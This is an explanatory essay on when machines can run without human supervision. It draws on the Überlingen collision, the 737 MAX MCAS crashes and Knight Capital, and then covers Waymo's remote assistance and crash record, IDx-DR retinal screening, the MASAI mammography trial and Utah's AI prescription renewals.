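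A message wrongly marked as junk can be recovered only if someone finds it. A person waiting for a plane ticket will look in the junk folder, but a person who isn't expecting a message from an old friend probably won't. Many services also delete junk after about 30 days, which makes the error permanent. It therefore makes sense for a filter to put doubtful messages in the folder and block outright only those that are almost certainly junk.

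Australia's debt notices could also be reversed in principle, but the recipient, not the agency that had made the mistake, had to do the work.

### When the machine supervises the person

Bainbridge noted that some failures develop faster than a person can respond. In such cases, engineers often have a person run the process and a machine step in, rather than the reverse.

In a typical pressurised-water nuclear reactor, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. When the protection system cuts the current, the rods fall into the core within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction. A common design has four sensors for each danger sign and cuts the current when any two of them indicate danger, so a single faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. If each sensor independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a real danger, the chance that at least three miss it and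 the reactor keeps running is about 4 in a billion.

That calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, but they may not. In 2008 two of the three sensors measuring the angle of the airflow on an Airbus A320 froze at similar wrong readings during a test flight near Perpignan. The computers rejected the third, which was correct. The aircraft crashed, killing all seven people on board.

A true fail-safe state is one that a machine can stay in without help. A reactor that has shut down still needs cooling, because its fuel goes on producing heat, at first about 7% of full power. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut itself down and emergency pumps began adding water. The operators, misled by their instruments, reduced the flow, and about half the core melted. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors also shut down automatically, but a tsunami then cut off power to the cooling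 systems, and three cores melted.

Automatic emergency braking uses radar or a camera to detect a vehicle ahead, and brakes if the driver hasn't. In 2017 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle in front 27% less often than cars with neither feature, and cars that could also brake by themselves did so 50% less often. Buyers who pay for safety features may be more careful drivers, but this would have helped both groups, so the gap between them is good evidence that automatic braking prevents crashes that a warning alone doesn't.

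The difference between warning a pilot and acting automatically is even clearer in fighter jets. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, a US Air Force release (Weber, 2024), attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that engineers tried six manual warning systems on the F-16 before the automatic system. But pilots can't respond to a warning if they are unconscious, which can happen when a tight turn drains the blood from their brains.

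The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't react to a prompt, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn and fell from over 3 miles to under 4,400 feet. He was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when the system pulled the aircraft up.

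Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations helped develop the system, so they have a reason to count generously, but a save is hard to dispute when the pilot was unconscious and heading for the ground. Before deployment, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure, though a run of that length can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 1 in 560.

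Airman Magazine lists three requirements for the system in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's flying, and prevent collisions. The break-even formula for human reviewers explains why preventing collisions comes last. Here the machine is the reviewer and the pilot makes the errors. Suppose 1 low pass in 100,000 would end in a crash and the system prevents 98% of those crashes, the share that the Air Force Research Laboratory says is preventable. If the system turned more than about 1 safe pass in 100,000 into a crash, it would kill more pilots than it saved. A needless climb is usually harmless, so the system has some leeway, but a machine that corrects people who rarely make mistakes must almost never be wrong itself.

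The system therefore waits until the last moment, when nearly every aircraft still heading for the ground is about to crash. Pilots can override it. The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading it on F-16s, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

### Überlingen: two sets of instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had a working Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and tells the two crews to move in opposite directions. Unlike with Auto GCAS, the pilots must fly the manoeuvre themselves.

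*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision. The planes were at the same height on crossing paths. Forty-three seconds before they collided, the Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain obeyed, but the Tupolev's crew had already started down and kept descending.

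One of the Tupolev's pilots, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction and warned of traffic to their right, but the Boeing was coming from their left. Eight seconds before the impact, the Tupolev's TCAS sounded a command to climb faster.

The controller didn't know that TCAS had given instructions. He was alone, covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled his visual collision warning. A controller in Karlsruhe saw a warning more than two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through by phone. An audible alarm sounded in the Swiss control room, but nobody noticed it.

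The Tupolev's crew had conflicting guidance on whether to follow the machine. Their operations manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction but also described air traffic control as having the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The BFU found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. It believed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first.

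TCAS protects two aircraft only if both crews follow it, because it gives them complementary instructions. A controller who steps in without seeing those instructions has a 50% chance of giving the wrong one. The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous, and international rules now require this. Some newer Airbus aircraft can fly the manoeuvre on autopilot.

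### The 737 MAX: one faulty sensor

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both, a program called MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to keep it up. Boeing had added MCAS because the new engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles.

Each 737 MAX had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the airflow, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. When that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. The pilots could counter this with a switch on the control column, but five seconds after they stopped, MCAS could start again. On the Indonesian flight, the captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft went into its final dive.

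Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the fault. The comparison couldn't have shown which sensor was right, but the aircraft could fly safely without MCAS, so the software could have switched MCAS off whenever the sensors disagreed. After the crashes, Boeing changed the software to do this. The new version also activates only once for each event and can't overpower a pilot pulling on the control column.

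The original safety case also relied on humans to supervise the system. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise unwanted movements of the tail and follow an existing procedure, but it had left MCAS out of their manuals. On the day before the Indonesian crash, the same aircraft had the same fault. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit suggested switching off the tail motor, and the flight landed safely. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but at high speed they couldn't move the tail enough by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again.

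### Knight Capital: no automatic stop

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock-market regulator, the SEC, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which was still on the eighth server. That function was meant to send small orders until a customer's order was full, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares already bought or sold and never retested the rest.

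When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for customer requests it had already filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with roughly $6.65 billion of unwanted positions.

Senior staff at Knight saw the positions building up, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account where the trades collected had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in about a second. A program that blocked new orders at the limit could have stopped the losses almost at once, and Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of its other trading.

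People had time to act before the market opened. Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated e-mails that morning referring to the old function, starting about an hour and a half before trading began. The e-mails weren't designed as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. After trading started, technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those servers too.

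Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to the SEC (2013). Unlike the pilots of the 737 MAX, its staff could have made the system safe by disconnecting it from the market, but they had no instructions on when to do so. A check of the eight servers by a second technician would also have helped.

### Conditions for leaving a machine alone

A machine can run without a supervisor if stopping is safe, or if somebody will find its errors while they are still easy to undo. A train, for example, stops when it loses its radio signal. Many automated decision systems could also have a safe stop, but their owners never built one. Australia's benefit system sent a bill when a recipient didn't reply to a letter, and Michigan's software treated silence as fraud. Either agency could have taken no action until it had better evidence, although it would have collected less money.

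The stop also has to work when the main system is wrong. A lift's brake can stop the car without the controller. MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, had no check on the sensor that gave it false readings. Knight Capital's trading limits relied on people, who needed minutes to understand a program that was making 1,500 trades a second.

When a person and a machine can both act, everyone involved needs to know in advance which has priority. Giving the machine priority makes sense if it is more reliable than a person in the time available, as TCAS is in the last half-minute before a collision, but not if it depends on one sensor. People also need a way to switch the machine off, and enough time and training to do so.

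When no one supervises a machine, the remaining staff matter more. The accidents in Manhattan, in Kuala Lumpur and at Knight Capital all began when staff were repairing, moving or updating a machine that normally ran by itself. Their employers needed to check this work more carefully than the machines' routine operation, for instance by having a second person confirm that no bypass was still in place.

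Designing a machine to stop safely is much easier when engineers can list nearly everything it will meet. A lift controller deals with a few dozen floors and a set of doors. Cars on open roads meet a far wider range of conditions, and a car that stops in a fast lane isn't safe.

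## Driverless taxis and the staff who answer their questions

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its support staff answer questions that the cars send, but they don't watch the cars. This makes Waymo a good test of whether human supervision can change form instead of ending.

### How a car asks for help

Remote assistance means that staff at a distance advise a vehicle without driving it. The software on board does the steering and braking throughout. When it meets something ambiguous, such as an odd arrangement of cones, the exchange goes roughly like this:

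1. The car sends a question. It keeps driving in the meantime, or waits if it has already stopped.
2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free agent with the right training for it.
3. The agent looks at the scene, then gives an answer or suggests a path.
4. The software compares the suggestion with what its sensors detect, and follows it, delays it or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a question from another car.

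Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that agents don't continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles. So nobody is on the loop, and nobody approves the car's ordinary decisions. But if a car stops and won't move until it gets an answer, the agent is in the loop for that decision.

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, uses a similar arrangement. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, explains that a truck has to stay safe even if nobody replies, for instance by pulling off the freeway. The main difference from cars whose drivers must be ready to take over is that no one has to react within seconds to prevent a crash.

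In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies, including Aurora and Waymo, about remote assistance. In its reply, Waymo described a case in which an agent proposed a path, but the car's software waited because a cyclist was about to ride into it. Waymo also wrote that its cars often send requests when they could proceed confidently without an answer, and that the car resolves the "vast majority" of requests itself before an agent responds.

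Agents don't get bored as monitors do, because they look at a car only when there is a question to answer. But they then have seconds to understand a street they hadn't been watching.

### How many questions 70 people can answer

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, which is about 23,800 miles an hour. If a moving car averages 15 miles an hour, only about 1,600 cars are moving at a typical moment, but that is still 23 per agent, too many for anyone to supervise by watching them in traffic.

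The same figures imply a limit on how often the cars can get help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so the fleet drives about 340 miles per agent hour. If each request takes a minute, an agent can handle at most 60 an hour, so the cars can get help at most once every 5.7 miles on average.

| Agent's time per request | Most requests per agent-hour | Most frequent possible rate |
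|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 240 | One every 1.4 miles |
| 30 seconds | 120 | One every 2.8 miles |
| 1 minute | 60 | One every 5.7 miles |
| 2 minutes | 30 | One every 11 miles |
| 5 minutes | 12 | One every 28 miles |

The true rate must be lower, because agents can't be busy every second and some of the 70 belong to a team that handles collisions and talks to the police. If agents are busy half the time, one-minute requests can come at most once every 11 miles. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, so the fleet drives about 10 miles per ride, including the miles without a passenger. This many agents therefore can't supervise the cars continuously, but they could still help on most trips.

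General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, said in 2023 that its cars requested help about once every four to five miles. If Waymo's cars did so that often, each agent would receive 68 to 85 requests an hour. Waymo says its cars' requests per mile have fallen considerably as the software has improved, but gives no numbers.

### The crash record

By Waymo's own count, its cars crash much less than human drivers do. Its regularly published comparison covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of June 2026. Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than the human benchmark, and 82% fewer that caused any reported injury. The 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58.

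The benchmark starts with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo's researchers then give more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, since crashes are more common in dense parts of a city.

They also count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two people drive 100 miles each and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A taxi company counts the crashes of its own cars, so the fair comparison is one per 100 miles. Using one per 200 miles would make a robotaxi that was as safe as a human driver look twice as dangerous.

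People don't report every crash to the police, whereas robotaxi companies have to report even minor ones to NHTSA, the car-safety regulator. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74% lower.

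Waymo doesn't adjust the human serious-injury rate, which if anything understates its lead. But it counts one of its own crashes as serious only when a police report confirms it, and it can't always get the report before publishing. With only 3 serious crashes, a few missing reports would noticeably change Waymo's rate. If the true number were 9, though, the reduction would still be about 84%.

Outsiders have checked parts of this work. Journals have peer-reviewed the method, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan, who said of an earlier update that the consistent results across cities support the conclusions. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for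 drivers of recent car models. The second figure helps answer the objection that Waymo is comparing new cars with old ones.

Critics still have some fair points. Quartz, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, notes that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance, catastrophic crashes are rare, and much of the data comes from the company or its partners.

The human drivers are from the same places, so the limit to mapped roads doesn't make the comparison unfair. Because of that limit, though, the result provides little evidence about driving in snow or on freeways.

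Deaths are too rare for anyone to compare death rates yet. At the average American rate of roughly 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, 271 million miles of driving would result in three or four deaths, so a count of one or five could easily be chance. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to judge.

Waymo would struggle to hide a crash that badly hurt someone, but it chooses the methods behind its own data, so more independent studies would help. Still, only a very large error could account for all of a 95% reduction.

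Waymo's safety record is strong evidence that a car can be safer than the average human driver without someone watching it continuously. It doesn't show what the agents contribute, because the cars could request help at any time. Waymo could measure this by recording what the software would have done without each answer and comparing that with what happened. The comparison would help it estimate how often agents prevented a mistake and how often they caused one.

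### The school bus in Austin

The clearest known case of an agent causing a mistake happened in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the accident investigators' preliminary account. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for this, and an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first to stop.

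Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went past before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody crashed, and the NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause.

Under the break-even formula, this was a false override, since the software had been right to stop. The software can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but that ability didn't help here. It had asked about the bus because it was unsure what it was looking at, and a car has no good way to check the answer to a question its sensors can't settle.

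Markey's staff wondered whether the agent had a US driving licence, and whether a slow connection had given them outdated information. Neither explanation fits well. The agent worked in Michigan, not in the Philippines, where Waymo employs about half its agents. The median one-way delay from Waymo's American centres is 0.15 seconds, and the stop arms were out the whole time.

Waiting a little longer for a school bus does almost no harm, but driving past one could kill a child. Waymo could therefore let one agent keep the car waiting but require two to send it on. If each agent wrongly sent the car on once in 100 such cases, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would do so only once in 10,000. Two agents looking at the same unclear picture would make the same mistake more often than that, but the second check would still be worth the short delay.

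Most of the known school-bus failures didn't begin with an agent's mistake, though. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software defect that let cars stop for a bus and then drive on before it had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Austin's school district had documented 19 illegal passings when Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. According to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Waymo refused the district's request.

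Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars for a software update, which it said it had completed in November 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA began examining the update a year later because most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened after the fix. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

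Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, estimates that Waymo's cars are perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying school-bus laws, though he calls the figure back-of-the-envelope. People break these laws too, as the drivers of the five other vehicles that passed the Austin bus did. A reader replied under his article that a car that is much safer overall may be worth having even if it is worse in a few rare situations.

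The reader is right about total injuries, but Waymo's crash comparison leaves out illegal passes that don't cause a collision, so the 95% figure can't reflect a dangerous habit until someone is hurt. Austin's buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses. Other cities may have the same problem without knowing it.

### Cars that don't know they should ask

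Remote assistance works only if the car's software detects its own uncertainty. Unlike a driver, a person waiting for questions can't notice an error the software has missed.

Freeway roadworks have exposed this weakness. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the department called this an "imminent hazard to public safety" and that Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times since 1 October. Three of these entries were on 9 November, three days after Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain to keep them away from closures.

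Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. But according to NHTSA, the cars could continue at speed inside a closed zone, and Waymo's planned remedy is software that detects when a car is in one. Nothing prompts a car to send staff a question about roadworks it hasn't detected, even if an attentive driver would have noticed the cones.

NHTSA describes another defect in which cars could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. As an interim fix, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its operations and changed its maps.

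In both cases, people responded by restricting where and when the cars could go. This kind of supervision, with a human in command, can be slow. California acted five months after Waymo's June recall of about 3,900 cars over problems in construction zones.

The worst known case of a driverless car misclassifying its situation involved Cruise. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over and dragged the woman about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because it found that the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

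Pulling over is usually the safe response to a collision, but Cruise's car caused harm while trying to do it. A person looking at the camera images might have kept the car still, but the software didn't wait for anyone to check. Waymo told Markey that its cars alert staff to a collision in about a tenth of a second and will pull over with or without confirmation. Waiting for an answer would leave some cars standing in traffic, but pulling over without one is safe only if the software can tell when somebody is under the car.

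### When every car asks at once

Dividing a week's miles by a week's staffing gives an average, but requests don't arrive evenly. A power cut can leave a whole fleet needing help at once, whereas an oddly parked lorry affects one car.

In December 2025 a fire cut the electricity to large parts of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm this. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog, so some cars waited too long for an answer. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that stalled cars blocked streets and delayed one emergency vehicle by 40 minutes. Waymo shut down the service, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

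If 1,000 robotaxis each send a question that takes one minute to answer, 70 agents need more than 14 minutes to answer them all, even if no other car needs help. Meanwhile, the cars still waiting for an answer are blocking junctions. Stopping protects a robotaxi's passengers from the car's own mistakes, but it can endanger other people if an ambulance is behind the car.

Hiring enough agents for the worst hour of the year would be expensive, since most of them would sit idle the rest of the time. Waymo responded to the power cut by giving its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are and will take cars out of service if necessary. That seems a sensible rule for any company whose cars may all need help at once, provided the company acts before requests for help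 start to queue.

### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025. In the early months an employee sat in the passenger seat, so that period doesn't show how the cars perform without one.

In normal operation, Tesla's remote staff respond to requests from the car or its passengers, much as Waymo's do. But Tesla told Markey in a letter that its staff may also drive a car remotely as a last resort, for example to move it if it has stopped in a bad place. They can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can't drive it faster than 10 miles an hour.

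Waymo has a more limited tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 miles an hour. The company said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

A remote driver depends on the connection much more than an adviser does. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 miles an hour, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time, far enough to reach a pedestrian who steps in front of it. Tesla says that its system checks the connection before accepting commands, but it didn't tell Markey how long the delay is.

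The same report criticises Waymo because messages from its overseas agents take 0.25 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for messages from its American agents. The delay matters much less for advice than for remote driving, because the agent needs several seconds to look at the scene and answer, and the car is still doing the driving.

### What the companies won't disclose

Markey asked all seven companies how often their staff help the cars, and they all refused to say. His office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims to have built autonomous vehicles.

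Waymo replied that the number of requests was a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It added that a raw count reveals little about the software when the cars resolve most requests alone. May Mobility said that the companies' figures weren't comparable and could mislead. Nuro cited security and privacy as well as commercial secrets. Motional gave a partial answer, saying that help with unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. That suggests its software now handles such obstacles better, but without the total number of interactions, we can't tell whether the cars ask for help less often.

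Waymo has a point about the raw count of questions. A car that asks more may be more cautious, and a company required to publish the number could improve it by making its cars ask less. The Austin agent's mistake and the San Francisco queue suggest that it would be more useful to publish figures such as how often an answer changes what the car does, how often the answer is wrong, and how long cars wait when demand is highest.

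The companies already collect much of this information. Waymo told Markey that it measures its agents on correctness and handling time and reviews a sample of their work, and Tesla said that it audits random help requests to see whether staff took the right action. An average error rate from these audits would be of very little use to competitors, and regulators could ask for it in confidence if the companies still objected to publishing it.

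## Medical tests and prescriptions without a clinician in each case

Waymo and Tesla check a sample of their remote staff's answers afterwards. Health services can audit an AI system in the same way, re-examining randomly chosen cases to estimate its overall error rate, but a wrong test result or prescription may harm a patient before anyone looks at it. The audit therefore follows two other safeguards, a trial before approval that measures how often the system is wrong and a referral rule that sends cases it can't handle to a clinician.

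### An eye test that no specialist reads

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Doctors can treat it if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects the disease in a family doctor's clinic. It was the first AI system the agency had allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the retinal image.

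A patient's visit goes like this:

1. A member of the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye.
2. Software checks whether the images are clear and show the right area. If not, the operator can try twice more.
3. If the images still aren't good enough, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and has up to three more attempts.
4. A second program looks for signs such as tiny bleeds, and within seconds reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy.
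5. A patient with a positive result goes to an eye specialist, and one whose images never pass the check needs to see one too. The others return for another test in a year.

The software therefore decides who sees a specialist, but the specialist decides on treatment.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the authorisation. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 clinics. The system's operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider images of the same eyes, and expert readers graded these without seeing the AI's results. The developer, IDx, paid for the trial, but a contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it until the trial ended.

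Of the 819 people with both a grading and an AI result, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the system detected 173 of them. After a small statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease that it detects) was 87.2%. Its specificity (the share of people without the disease that it clears) was 90.7%. It detected all 16 people with the most advanced form.

The researchers recruited some participants because their high blood sugar made the disease more likely. Among the rest, about 19% had it. If a clinic tests 1,000 patients like these, the system will refer about 244, of whom 169 have the disease. It will send the other 756 home, including 25 who have the disease. The system could still detect it in those 25 a year later, if they return.

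Another 33 people got no result because their images were too poor. Ten of them had the disease, so a clinic that treated "no result" as "no disease" would miss many cases.

A specialist examining every patient wouldn't necessarily find more cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies of different patients, in which ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases against the same grading standard. But a specialist might notice other diseases. The system didn't flag 6 people with a possible sign of glaucoma or 13 with signs linked to macular degeneration, because its developers hadn't designed it to look for either.

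The best argument for the autonomous retinal test is that more people might take it. If half of patients see a specialist who never misses a case, specialists will find half of the cases. A test that finds 87% of cases will find more than that once more than about 57% of patients take it. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, which reviews earlier retinal systems, reports that an autonomous test raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100% in a randomised trial.

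The same paper reports that another system, EyeArt, detected 95.7% of the cases that needed referral in 30,405 English screening episodes. That figure doesn't show how many people it would have referred unnecessarily. Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, ran EyeArt on images from 101,710 past visits to 404 clinics. Studies like these cover far more ordinary patients than pre-approval trials do, but the manufacturer's staff helped produce the 2019 study, and the software's answers didn't affect patients' care.

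There is less evidence about the accuracy of IDx-DR once clinics rely on its results. Its maker reports that over 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. By design, no specialist reads the images there, so a missed case is much harder to discover than in the trial.

### One radiologist instead of two

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could identify the scans that need only one radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either reading by two radiologists without AI or AI-supported reading.

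In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologist saw the score from the start, but turned on the software's marks around suspicious areas only after reading the scan. The radiologist then cleared the woman, recalled her for more tests, or sent a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. The software failed for 342 women, who received the standard reading by two people instead.

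*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results after two years of follow-up. They cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due.

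| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Screening found 338 of the 420 known cancers in the AI group (a sensitivity of 80.5%) and 262 of 355 (73.8%) in the other group.

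There were 11 fewer interval cancers with AI, but a difference that small could easily be chance (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The evidence on missed cancers is therefore weaker than Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* suggests with its headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases". The researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher, and narrowly succeeded.

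AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms in that time. Finding them early may spare some women harsher treatment later, but others may have had a tumour that would never have harmed them. The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring, since 53 of the extra 76 were invasive and there was no increase in the lowest-grade tumours that hadn't yet spread into surrounding tissue. The next round of screening should show whether advanced cancers become rarer.

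MASAI is good evidence for dropping the second reader in most cases, but not for removing radiologists entirely, because at least one read every scan. The software marked 655 scans as extra-high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling all 655 automatically would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 among women screened with AI. The trial also didn't test letting the software clear low-risk scans alone, so it can't show what the single reader adds on those scans.

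The researchers showed radiologists the scores to make them slower to recall women with low scores and more careful with women with high ones. This works as long as the scores are accurate, but a radiologist who is less careful with a low score is less likely to notice when it is wrong. The trial took place in one region, with one make of scanner and one AI product, and most of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. If radiologists lose skill by working with AI, as the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study may have, future radiologists may not do as well.

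Many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions by itself, using a system from Doctronic, a New York startup. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene.

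A patient confirms that they are in Utah and requests a renewal online for $4. The system verifies the existing prescription and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug is still working. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It covers only about 190 common drugs and may not start a new drug, change the treatment or handle controlled substances. It must refer a case to a physician if the information conflicts, the case is complicated or the guidelines don't cover it. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

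The state planned to reduce the physicians' role in three phases, which the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out:

| Phase | Physician's role | Number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| One | Approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 |
| Two | Reviews every renewal soon afterwards | Next 1,000 |
| Three | Checks a random sample | Everyone else |

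The patient numbers come from Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, instead reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be a much stricter test.

Utah has published results for the first five months, when physicians still reviewed every recommendation. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious.

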